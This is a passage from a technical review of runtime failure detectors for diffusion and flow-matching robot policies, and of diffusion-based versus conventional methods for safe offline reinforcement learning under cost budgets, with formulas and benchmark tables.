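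An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and disagreement between their outputs is a sign that the input is unfamiliar. An ensemble of five conventional policies needs five network passes per decision, while an ensemble of five diffusion policies needs 50 if each policy uses ten denoising steps. None of the detector studies in this section tested a conventional RL policy, so they don't show which kind of policy is easier to monitor.

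### Sentinel

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes Sentinel, a 2024 system that runs two monitors at once. One detects erratic behaviour and the other detects a lack of progress.

The first monitor, STAC, uses the overlap between action chunks. If a policy predicts 16 actions and executes 8, the last 8 actions of one chunk cover the same moments as the first 8 of the next. STAC samples a batch of chunks at each decision and adds up the changes:

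$$\eta_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} D(P_{j-1}, Q_j)$$

Here $P_{j-1}$ is the earlier batch's distribution over the overlapping actions, $Q_j$ is the later batch's, and $D$ measures the distance between them. STAC raises an alarm when $\eta_n$ exceeds a threshold that about 95% of successful calibration runs stayed below.

The second monitor prompts a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to judge from video of the run so far whether the robot is failing. The prompt also includes a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia argues that this is fast enough to detect that a robot has stalled or put an object in the wrong place, while STAC handles the urgent cases.

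| Test | Monitor | Failures caught | Good runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated | STAC | 99% | 94% |
| Closing a box, simulated | Vision-language model | 77% | 91% |
| Closing a box, simulated | Both | 100% | 87% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | STAC | 80% | 90% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | Vision-language model | 90% | 100% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | Both | 100% | 90% |

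The failures in the box test were mostly erratic. In tests where the robot mostly failed to make progress, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% and increased false alarms by seven percentage points.

Agia reports that Sentinel detected over 97% of failures across its simulated and real tests. The real test had only ten failed and ten successful runs. Catching all ten failures is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a long-run miss rate of up to 26%.

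STAC did less well when other researchers tested it on Agia's own data for pushing a T-shaped block. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with over 90% in Agia's tests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing scores 50%. Römer and colleagues tuned every detector for early warning as well as accuracy, which may explain part of the gap.

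They also object to the running total because it grows with the length of the run. Suppose a successful run takes 20 decisions, each decision adds about 1 to the total, and the threshold is 25. A failing run that continues for 40 decisions will cross the threshold at the 26th, even if none of its individual scores is unusual. A time limit would have raised the same alarm. In their tests, running totals did much better on tasks where failed runs lasted far longer than successful ones.

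STAC can also raise a false alarm when the policy's samples narrow to one route. If one batch of samples splits between left and right of the post and the next batch all goes left, the distance $D$ is large even though the policy has not failed.

### Detectors that learn from successful runs

Engineers can't list every way a robot might fail, and causing failures on purpose can damage the robot. FAIL-Detect, the method of Xu and colleagues, is therefore trained only on successful runs. Its best-performing score, logpZO, uses a flow-matching model that turns noise into observation features. The detector runs this model backwards from the current observation and takes the squared length of the resulting vector as the score. The vector is ordinary Gaussian noise for a familiar observation and tends to be longer for an unfamiliar one.

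A robot's features change during a task, so FAIL-Detect compares the score with a threshold that also changes over time. It sets this threshold using conformal prediction, so that the score of a new successful run should stay below it throughout the run with a chosen probability. This controls the rate of false alarms but does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. These averages appear to use the best-performing detection score for each setting, so an engineer who has to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. In the same study, STAC took 1.45 seconds per decision, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO, and it usually raised its alarms after the time an average successful run took to finish.

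The false-alarm guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues had a robot fold a crumpled towel, and had it wipe with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. Some detectors flagged nearly every successful run in these tests. Many of those runs were slow or jerky. Recalibrating in the new scene helped, but it requires several successful runs there first.

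FIPER (Römer et al., October 2025) is designed to distinguish real failures from unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle. It raises an alarm only when two scores are both high.

1. The novelty score uses two small networks on top of the policy's own image encoder. One, $g$, has random weights that never change. The other, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce its output on observations from successful runs. On unfamiliar observations the two outputs differ, and the score is $\lVert f_\theta(O_t) - g(O_t)\rVert$.
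2. The uncertainty score samples a batch of action chunks and adds up the entropy of the predicted positions at each of the $H$ moments in a chunk:

$$s(O_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat E\big(a_{t+i}^{(1)}, \dots, a_{t+i}^{(B)}\big)$$

where $B$ is the number of samples and $\hat E$ is the entropy after sorting them into bins. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent decisions, because a policy can often recover from one odd image.

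FIPER calibrates both thresholds on 50 successful runs in simulation and 10 on real robots. Across five tasks, it detected 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs, for an average balanced accuracy of 78%. The best older method, logpZO, averaged 69%. These tests included deliberately altered scenes, so the false-alarm rate might be lower in familiar ones. The thresholds used for these results have no conformal guarantee. With thresholds that do, FIPER detected 72% of failures and raised no alarm in 84% of successful runs.

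### Detectors that learn from failures

A robot model that follows spoken or written instructions will receive tasks for which nobody has calibrated a detector. *SAFE* (2025) trains one detector for many tasks, using both successful and failed runs. The detector uses a network of one or two layers to turn features from the robot model's last layer into a failure score in less than a millisecond.

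In simulation, *SAFE* measured the probability that a detector scores a failed run higher than a successful one, which is 50% for random guessing. On tasks absent from training, the two versions of SAFE's detector averaged 77% and 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative. STAC scored 48% with the flow-matching model π0, no better than guessing, but it used only ten samples per decision instead of the 256 in its original design. SAFE's detector also worked with OpenVLA, a robot model that produces actions one token at a time without denoising, so this kind of monitoring is not limited to diffusion models.

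Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, identify a flaw in this training. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and drop it ten seconds later, but *SAFE* labels every moment of that run as a failure. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, compares only the highest scores $s_t$ of a failed and a successful run:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ m - \max_t s_t^{\text{failed}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{good}}\big)$$

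The loss falls to zero once the failed run's peak score is higher by the margin $m$. A second term finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average score after the rise above the average before it, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.

In May 2026, Park and colleagues tested failure detectors on a real robot arm running π0.5. The policy succeeded in 61% of runs with cubes and 64% of runs with kitchen objects. For each type of object, the team trained the detectors on three tasks and tested them on new runs of those tasks and on a fourth, unseen task. The table gives balanced accuracy.

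| Detector | Cubes, seen tasks | Cubes, unseen task | Kitchen, seen tasks | Kitchen, unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.693 | 0.644 |
| Distance to clusters | 0.525 | 0.472 | 0.541 | 0.566 |
| Random network (as in FIPER) | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.679 | 0.615 |
| logpZO | 0.699 | 0.660 | 0.895 | 0.837 |
| *SAFE*, recurrent version | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.846 | 0.595 |
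| *SAFE*, summed version | 0.992 | 0.797 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.968 | 0.972 |

The first five rows are novelty detectors. Park and colleagues adapted them to use failed runs as well as successful ones, but they still performed poorly, mostly scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, although logpZO did much better in the kitchen. The test left out STAC and FIPER's uncertainty score because drawing many samples from such a large model was too slow on the real robot.

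Hide-and-Seek's scores are high, but each test set had only 36 or 40 runs. With about 15 failures among 40 runs, one more missed failure lowers the balanced accuracy by about three percentage points. The method scored lower on a simulated benchmark with π0.5, reaching 0.713 on unseen tasks.

All these detectors need access to the policy's features or actions. *OLED* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) uses only camera images. A language model writes rules for the task, such as "the pen must not fall before it reaches the plate", and a fast vision model checks them during the run. Balanced accuracy was 83% on a simulated dataset but 71%, 70% and 54% on three real ones. On the last, OLED raised false alarms in 60% of successful runs. On the real dataset where OLED scored 71%, a larger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 79% using an older way of checking rules, but it typically took 6.2 seconds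 to respond, compared with 0.33 seconds for OLED.

### Why most alarms may be false

Balanced accuracy gives failed and successful runs equal weight, but a useful robot succeeds far more often than it fails. Suppose it fails in 10 of 1,000 runs. A detector that catches 97% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of good runs gives about

$$0.97 \times 10 \approx 10 \ \text{true alarms}, \qquad 0.05 \times 990 \approx 50 \ \text{false alarms}$$

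Only one alarm in six is real, although the balanced accuracy is 96%.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 5% | 10 | 50 | 16% |
| 10 | 91% (FIPER's average) | 35% | 9 | 347 | 3% |
| 400 | 97% | 5% | 388 | 30 | 93% |

The last row resembles the π0.5 tests, in which nearly four runs in ten failed. A detector can therefore look excellent while a policy is unreliable, then become a nuisance once the policy improves. If an operator spends two minutes on each alarm, the 50 false alarms in the first row take up 100 minutes.

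In the first row, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half the alarms to be real. Conformal prediction needs at least 99 successful calibration runs to guarantee that rate. The real-robot tests of Sentinel and FIPER used ten, so the lowest rate they could guarantee was 1 in 11, or about 9%.

### How much warning an alarm gives

FIPER's alarms came on average 30% of the way through the time allowed for a task. This time is measured from the start of the run, so it doesn't show how long before the failure the alarm came. A detector that raised an alarm at the start of every run would get a perfect detection time without distinguishing failures from successes. Römer and colleagues therefore also report a score that rewards early alarms but penalizes false ones.

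Park and colleagues measured more directly, in simulation, how early the alarms came. GPT-5.2 marked on video when each failure began, and four human raters accepted 91% of its marks. Hide-and-Seek raised its alarms before that moment by an average of 2% to 8% of the run's length, or 0.6 to 2.4 seconds in a 30-second run. The summed version of *SAFE* was late in three of four settings, in one of them by 27% of the run. Agia describes Sentinel as detecting failures while they occur, and it is not designed to give advance warning.

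Part of the lead disappears before the robot can react. Suppose a detector scores a run only when the policy produces a new chunk, every 0.8 seconds, and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop. With the computing times that Xu and colleagues measured, the longest delay is

$$0.8 + 0.04 + 0.2 = 1.04 \ \text{s for logpZO}, \qquad 0.8 + 1.45 + 0.2 = 2.45 \ \text{s for STAC}$$

Failures are detected early enough to save a task after a poor grasp, but in the slower case a hand moving at 1 metre per second would travel almost two and a half metres first.

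### Confident errors

Scores based on disagreement miss failures in which the policy makes the same mistake every time. For example, the cup-grasping policy that replayed recorded motions in unfamiliar scenes could produce samples that agree closely and successive chunks that match. STAC's 44% detection rate for failures of progress reflects this weakness.

FIPER has the same gap because it raises an alarm only when both scores are high. In Römer and colleagues' tests, a version that raised an alarm when either score was high caught every failure but also flagged 95% of good runs. With a stricter threshold, that version caught 93% of failures and flagged 57% of good runs. They suggest using either score alone to trigger the alarm in settings where a failure could hurt people.

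Checking for unusual features can catch a confident error if the scene looks unusual. It may also help detect tampering, which strongly changed the image encoder's output in Chen and colleagues' tests. Measuring disagreement between samples would be less useful if the tampering shifted them all the same way, because they would still mostly agree. None of these monitoring studies tested a deliberate attack, and an attacker who knows the detector could try to keep its score low while causing a failure.

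Other errors show no early signs. If a familiar box is unusually heavy, the image and the model's samples may look the same as in a successful run until the box slips. A progress check can detect the slip, and a force sensor might detect the extra weight sooner. It is easier to detect a planned path that runs through a bed, because the path can be compared with an up-to-date map regardless of how confident the network is.

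### What to do after an alarm

*SAFE* lists three responses to a detected failure: stop, go back to an earlier state, or ask a person for help. The right one depends on the situation. An arm that has put a carrot in the wrong bowl can wait for an operator, but one carrying a full glass may need to set it down first.

Restarting the same policy may not help, because a robot that resumes from the scene where it failed could repeat its error, as Cowling's motionless arm did. Switching to a backup controller or a plan from a verified library depends less on the failed policy, but requires one that works from the robot's current state.

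A monitor can also help choose the next action before anything goes wrong. Park and colleagues sampled several action chunks from π0 at each decision and executed the one with the lowest failure score. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%. But this selection can favor actions to which the detector wrongly gives low failure scores, which also makes later alarms from the same detector less informative.

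Apart from that experiment, these studies measured the accuracy and timing of alarms but not whether the response prevented harm. A filter such as PACS doesn't need an alarm to prevent collisions with people.

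## How do they compare with conventional reinforcement-learning policies on the same tasks?

On the main shared benchmark for safe offline RL, the best diffusion methods stay within a safety budget on more tasks than older conventional policies do. But in November 2026, a policy without denoising stayed within budget on all 26 tasks it was tested on and ran more than ten times as fast as a leading diffusion policy. How a policy is trained seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses denoising.

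### Reward under a cost budget

In offline safe RL, every step in the fixed dataset has a cost as well as a reward. The cost is positive when the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a forbidden area. The usual aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the total cost of a run and $\kappa$ the budget. Many conventional methods learn one value function for reward and another for cost. They then train the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times the overspend, and adjust $\lambda$ as in the primal-dual method.

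A budget on average cost allows rare disasters. Suppose the cost counts the moments a robot spends pressing against a person, and the budget is 10 per run. A robot meets the budget if it does this for 10 moments in every run, or if it never does it in 99 runs and then does it for 1,000 moments in the hundredth. Published scores often average 60 runs, 20 for each of three trained networks, which leaves a 55% chance of missing an event that happens in one run out of a hundred.

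The shared benchmark is DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has 38 simulated tasks and over 75,000 recorded trajectories. In some tasks, a small robot must reach goals or push buttons safely. Others limit the speed of walking robots, and nine involve driving in traffic. A reward of 0 is the lowest return recorded for the task, and 1 is the highest. Researchers divide the cost by the budget, so a policy counts as safe if its average cost is at most 1.

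Liu and colleagues found that conventional methods based on value functions produced policies that were too risky on some tasks and too cautious on others. One of them, CPQ, had a safety cost 12.5 times the limit on a car task. On driving tasks it had almost no cost, but its reward was lower than that of the worst recorded run. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the cost estimates, since underestimating cost makes a policy too risky and overestimating it makes the policy too cautious. Imitating only the recorded runs that stayed within the limit led to a lower average cost than any of these methods in two of the three groups of tasks.

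### Three diffusion methods

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) adapt Diffuser into TREBI, which is designed to keep every run within budget, not just the average. At each denoising step, TREBI estimates the total cost of the draft plan. If the estimate is within budget, guidance follows the reward gradient $\nabla R$. Otherwise, it follows $\nabla R - n\nabla C$, where $n$ sets the weight on cost. After each action, TREBI subtracts the cost incurred from the remaining budget.

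Lin and colleagues also tested TREBI on a real advertising platform, where it missed advertisers' targets for return on investment in 14.7% of cases. Four conventional methods missed them in 18.7% to 22.9%. The researchers trained two of the four for a single budget, which put those two at a disadvantage because real budgets ranged from 20 to about 2,000.

FISOR drops the budget and tries to avoid every violation. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, train it to estimate a hazard value for each state:

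$$V_h(s) = \min_\pi \max_t\, h(s_t)$$

where $h$ is positive in unsafe states and at most zero in safe ones. The value is positive if no policy can avoid a future violation. A car that has not yet hit a wall but can no longer brake in time therefore has a positive hazard value. Where safety is still possible, FISOR learns from recorded actions that keep it possible, with more weight on those that earn more reward. Elsewhere, it favours actions that reduce the violation. Its diffusion policy then draws 16 actions and executes the one with the lowest estimated hazard.

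Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD) returns to planning with a budget. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the distribution

$$p^*(\tau \mid l) \propto p(\tau)\;\mathbf{1}[C(\tau) \le l]\;\exp(\lambda R(\tau))$$

where $l$ is the budget. The middle factor is 1 for plans within budget and 0 for all others. Because it is flat on both sides of the limit, it has no useful gradient. SDGD therefore gives the budget to the denoising network as a label and uses a gradient only for reward:

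$$(1+w)\,s_\theta(\tau^i, l) - w\,s_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing) + \lambda\nabla R_\phi(\tau^i)$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the learned score, $w$ sets the strength of the budget label and $R_\phi$ is the reward predictor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had proposed the same division in *Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning*.

The reward gradient can still make plans exceed the cost budget, because recorded trajectories with high returns often have high costs too. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the return of every trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps, since the robot would execute those steps before it could replan. They do this before training the reward predictor, and the penalty is large enough that every penalized trajectory ranks below all the unpenalized ones.

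Two tests support this design. Chen and colleagues found that cost predictions from noisy drafts, which TREBI relies on, correlated only weakly and erratically with true costs. They also swapped the two roles, using a gradient for cost and a label for reward. This version exceeded the budget on all five tasks they tried, and on one the cost was 3.84 instead of 0.03.

The table combines two comparisons. Zheng and colleagues set the budget at 10 for one group of tasks and 5 for the rest, while Chen and colleagues set it at 10 for every task. The last two columns also come from Chen and colleagues.

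| Method | Kind | Within budget, Zheng and colleagues (26 tasks) | Within budget, Chen and colleagues (38 tasks) | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | Conventional | 2 | 2 | 0.46 | 6.72 |
| CPQ | Conventional | 13 | 14 | 0.20 | 7.54 |
| CCAC | Conventional, takes the budget as input | not tested | 20 | 0.18 | 5.38 |
| CAPS | Switches among several policies | not tested | 21 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
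| CDT | Transformer without denoising | 8 | 16 | 0.41 | 2.61 |
| TREBI | Diffusion planner | 5 | 15 | 0.28 | 1.94 |
| FISOR | Diffusion policy | 26 | 27 | 0.35 | 1.90 |
| SDGD | Diffusion planner | not tested | 36 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

Diffusion alone does not explain the ranking, since TREBI, which uses it, did worse than CPQ in the first comparison and worse than both CAPS and CCAC in the second. SDGD exceeded the cost budget on two tasks, by factors of 2.7 and 4.6. FISOR stayed within the budget on all 26 tasks in its own test but did not meet the stricter aim of no violations. On a task where a car pushes an object, its average cost per run was 0.89 of the budget, or almost nine of the ten units allowed.

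### Why the comparisons are uneven

The same method can look safe in one paper and unsafe in another. On an easier version of the pushing task, FISOR's cost is 0.28 in its own paper and 1.75 in the SDGD paper, although both use a budget of 10. Results also depend on the budget. On one car task, a policy trained to imitate all the recorded runs had a cost of 0.33 under Liu and colleagues' original, looser budgets, but 1.54 with a budget of 10.

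Tuning also differs between methods. Zheng and colleagues used the same settings for FISOR on every task, whereas CDT needs a suitable target return for each budget. Researchers often reuse published scores rather than rerun older methods. For example, CPQ's cost of 40.06 on one car task appears in three of the papers discussed here. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) compares methods more carefully, giving its baselines the same cost thresholds and number of training steps and rerunning some of them, but it does not equalize network sizes.

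FISOR also has an advantage over a policy that outputs only one action because it chooses among 16, but a conventional policy with a random output could use the same check. Drawing more candidates does not always help. In *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025), an ordinary diffusion planner improved at first as it drew more samples, then got much worse because many of its plans were dynamically infeasible.

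### Does denoising itself make a policy safer?

In the cleanest test, Zheng and colleagues replaced FISOR's diffusion policy with a conventional Gaussian one, which outputs a mean action and a spread, and left the rest of the method unchanged. In a separate test, they kept the diffusion policy but removed the part of training that teaches it what to do once a violation is unavoidable. The table shows the cost relative to the budget.

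| Car task | Gaussian policy | Diffusion, without training for unavoidable violations | Full FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, easier | 0.72 | 4.61 | 0.26 |
| Buttons, harder | 1.73 | 6.53 | 0.58 |
| Pushing, easier | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Pushing, harder | 4.45 | 3.10 | 0.89 |
| Goals, easier | 2.71 | 4.00 | 0.83 |
| Goals, harder | 2.82 | 5.46 | 0.33 |

The Gaussian policy exceeded the budget on five of the six tasks, while full FISOR stayed within it on all six, so diffusion clearly helped here. But removing part of the training raised the average cost more, to 4.1, compared with 2.3 for the Gaussian policy. The comparison doesn't include rewards, so it doesn't show whether the lower costs came with worse performance.

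*EpiFlow* (2026) made a similar comparison within another safety method. Flow matching performed best, followed by Diffusion-QL, while a simpler policy that imitated weighted data performed poorly. *EpiFlow* attributes the simpler policy's poor performance to its limited ability to represent different actions.

A policy can represent varied actions without denoising. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, introduced FOCAL, which turns the state and a short random vector into an action in one pass. It uses the same kind of hazard estimate as FISOR, but in safe states it trains each output $\hat a$ with the loss

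$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 - \lambda\, Q_r(s, \hat a)$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $Q_r$ the estimated return. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat a = a + \frac{\lambda}{2}\nabla Q_r(s, \hat a)$. If the slope of $Q_r$ never exceeds $L$, the training target therefore lies within $\lambda L/2$ of the recorded action. The bound does not cover the actions that FOCAL generates after training.

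FISOR instead weights recorded actions by an exponential of their estimated advantage, which magnifies errors in the estimate. An overestimate of three units in the exponent makes an action count 20 times as much as it should, unless a cap limits the weight. But weighting only changes how much each recorded action counts, whereas following a gradient can produce actions that aren't in the data. When Keswani and colleagues used capped exponential weights in FOCAL, its cost exceeded the budget several times during training on both tasks they tried, while with the gradient it stayed below the budget.

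FOCAL and FISOR both kept within budget on all 26 tasks in Keswani and colleagues' comparison, a slightly different set from FISOR's own.

| Group of tasks | FOCAL reward | FOCAL cost | FISOR reward | FISOR cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small robots and speed limits | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Running and circling | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Driving | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

FOCAL earned more reward in two groups, but in the driving tasks it used far more of the budget for about the same reward.

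Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trade Off Safety*, show how far the two classes overlap. They use a diffusion model only during training and run an ordinary Gaussian policy. The diffusion model $\mu$ first learns the recorded behaviour, and the Gaussian policy $\pi$ then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

where $\beta$ sets how freely the policy may depart from the data. This divergence penalizes actions that $\mu$ considers unlikely, but not the omission of a recorded alternative. At the post, for example, the policy can commit to one side instead of averaging the two routes. The diffusion model's score supplies the gradient, so training never has to run the full denoising process.

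The method also minimizes cost when the estimated cost is well over budget and maximizes reward when it is well under. Near the limit, it removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, then combines the two. To guard against underestimating cost, Guo and colleagues train several cost networks and add a multiple of the spread of their estimates to the average.

This policy met the budget on all 11 tasks Guo and colleagues report, with an average reward of 0.81 and a cost of 0.33. CAPS and imitation of safe runs each met it on seven. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the budget as 10 for four of the tasks. Some rewards are strikingly high, such as 0.91 without any cost on one car task, where FOCAL earned 0.61 and SDGD 0.29 in their own papers. Neither paper tested Guo and colleagues' method, and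 scores again vary between studies. On the hopping robot, CAPS earned 0.83 in Guo and colleagues' comparison and 0.17 in Chen and colleagues', within budget both times.

### Changing the budget without retraining

A delivery robot might have a tight budget in a crowded ward and a looser one in an empty corridor. Chen and colleagues ran one trained SDGD model with budgets of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks. It stayed within each budget and earned more reward as the budget grew. They also raised the budget during a run, from 1 to 3 to 10, and the cost stayed below the current budget. TREBI also needs only one training run to handle different budgets, and Lin and colleagues tested it with five per task.

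Conventional policies can also adapt to different budgets if designed to. CCAC takes the budget as an input, CAPS switches among policies, and the policy in *Beyond Hard Constraints* takes the remaining budget into account at every step. SDGD's advantage over CCAC and CAPS is that it adapts more reliably, staying within budget on many more tasks. Guo and colleagues' method uses the budget during training, so a new budget requires a new policy. FISOR and FOCAL have no adjustable budget, so they don't take more risk when the limit is looser.

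These experiments changed the budget but not the task. A planner that uses guidance as Diffuser does can also adapt to a new reward without retraining its denoising network, whereas a conventional policy must take the goal as an input to do so. New obstacles still require projection or barrier methods.

### Decision time and few-step policies

Keswani and colleagues timed how long each method took to run a simulated walking robot for 1,000 steps, including the time spent on the simulation. FISOR took about 18 seconds and FOCAL took 1.43 seconds. CPQ and COptiDICE took less than a second but exceeded the safety limit on this task. Planners are slower. On an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor, SDGD made 2.1 decisions a second and TREBI made 1.1, so SDGD would take about eight minutes to make 1,000 decisions. The two papers used different hardware and tasks, but those differences can hardly explain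 the whole gap.

Most of the difference in computation per action comes from the number of network passes. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one pass per action for a Gaussian policy, 5 to 100 for a diffusion policy and 1 to 10 for a flow-matching policy. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) compared flow matching with diffusion on a simulated humanoid maze task, keeping the rest of the method the same. Flow matching performed well even with very few steps.

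Distillation trains a second network to reproduce in one pass what the original produces in many. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes several policies that generate an action in one step, including FQL, which distils a flow-matching policy. These tests measure task performance and do not show whether faster sampling causes more violations. It might, since Aithal and colleagues' models blended clusters more often with fewer denoising steps. FOCAL and Guo and colleagues' policy show that a one-pass policy can meet an average budget, but neither is a faster copy of a diffusion policy whose safety was known.

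### Diffusion policies trained by reinforcement learning

"Diffusion" describes how a policy produces actions, while "reinforcement learning" describes how it learns, so a policy can be both. Diffusion-QL, for example, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}(\theta) - \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, a_\theta)\big]$$

where $a_\theta$ is an action that the policy generates and $\eta$ sets the weight on value. As with $\lambda$ in FOCAL, a larger $\eta$ allows actions farther from the recordings. Another method, DPPO, treats each denoising step as a decision and fine-tunes the network with rewards from new runs.

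*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves the trained network unchanged and uses RL to choose its starting noise. Its method, DSRL, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. On ten offline tasks, the method greatly improved on the unsteered policy and matched or beat the best earlier results on about half.

Steering leaves the network unchanged, so it is limited to actions the policy can already generate, but like strong guidance, it can make rare actions common. If the reward depends only on speed, RL may learn to choose the one starting noise in a thousand that makes an arm swing quickly past a person's hand. Steering can also produce actions unlike those in the training data if it selects noise far larger than any used in training.

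The ten tasks measure performance, not safety costs, so they can't show whether steering increased violations. Chen and colleagues tested a different way of pushing for reward, SDGD's guidance, on driving tasks. With a weak budget label ($w = 1$), raising the reward scale from the lowest to the highest value they tried increased the reward from 0.39 to 0.51 and the cost from 0.14 to 1.84. With a strong label ($w = 8$), the same change increased the cost only from 0.11 to 0.21, but it reduced the reward from 0.41 to 0.31.
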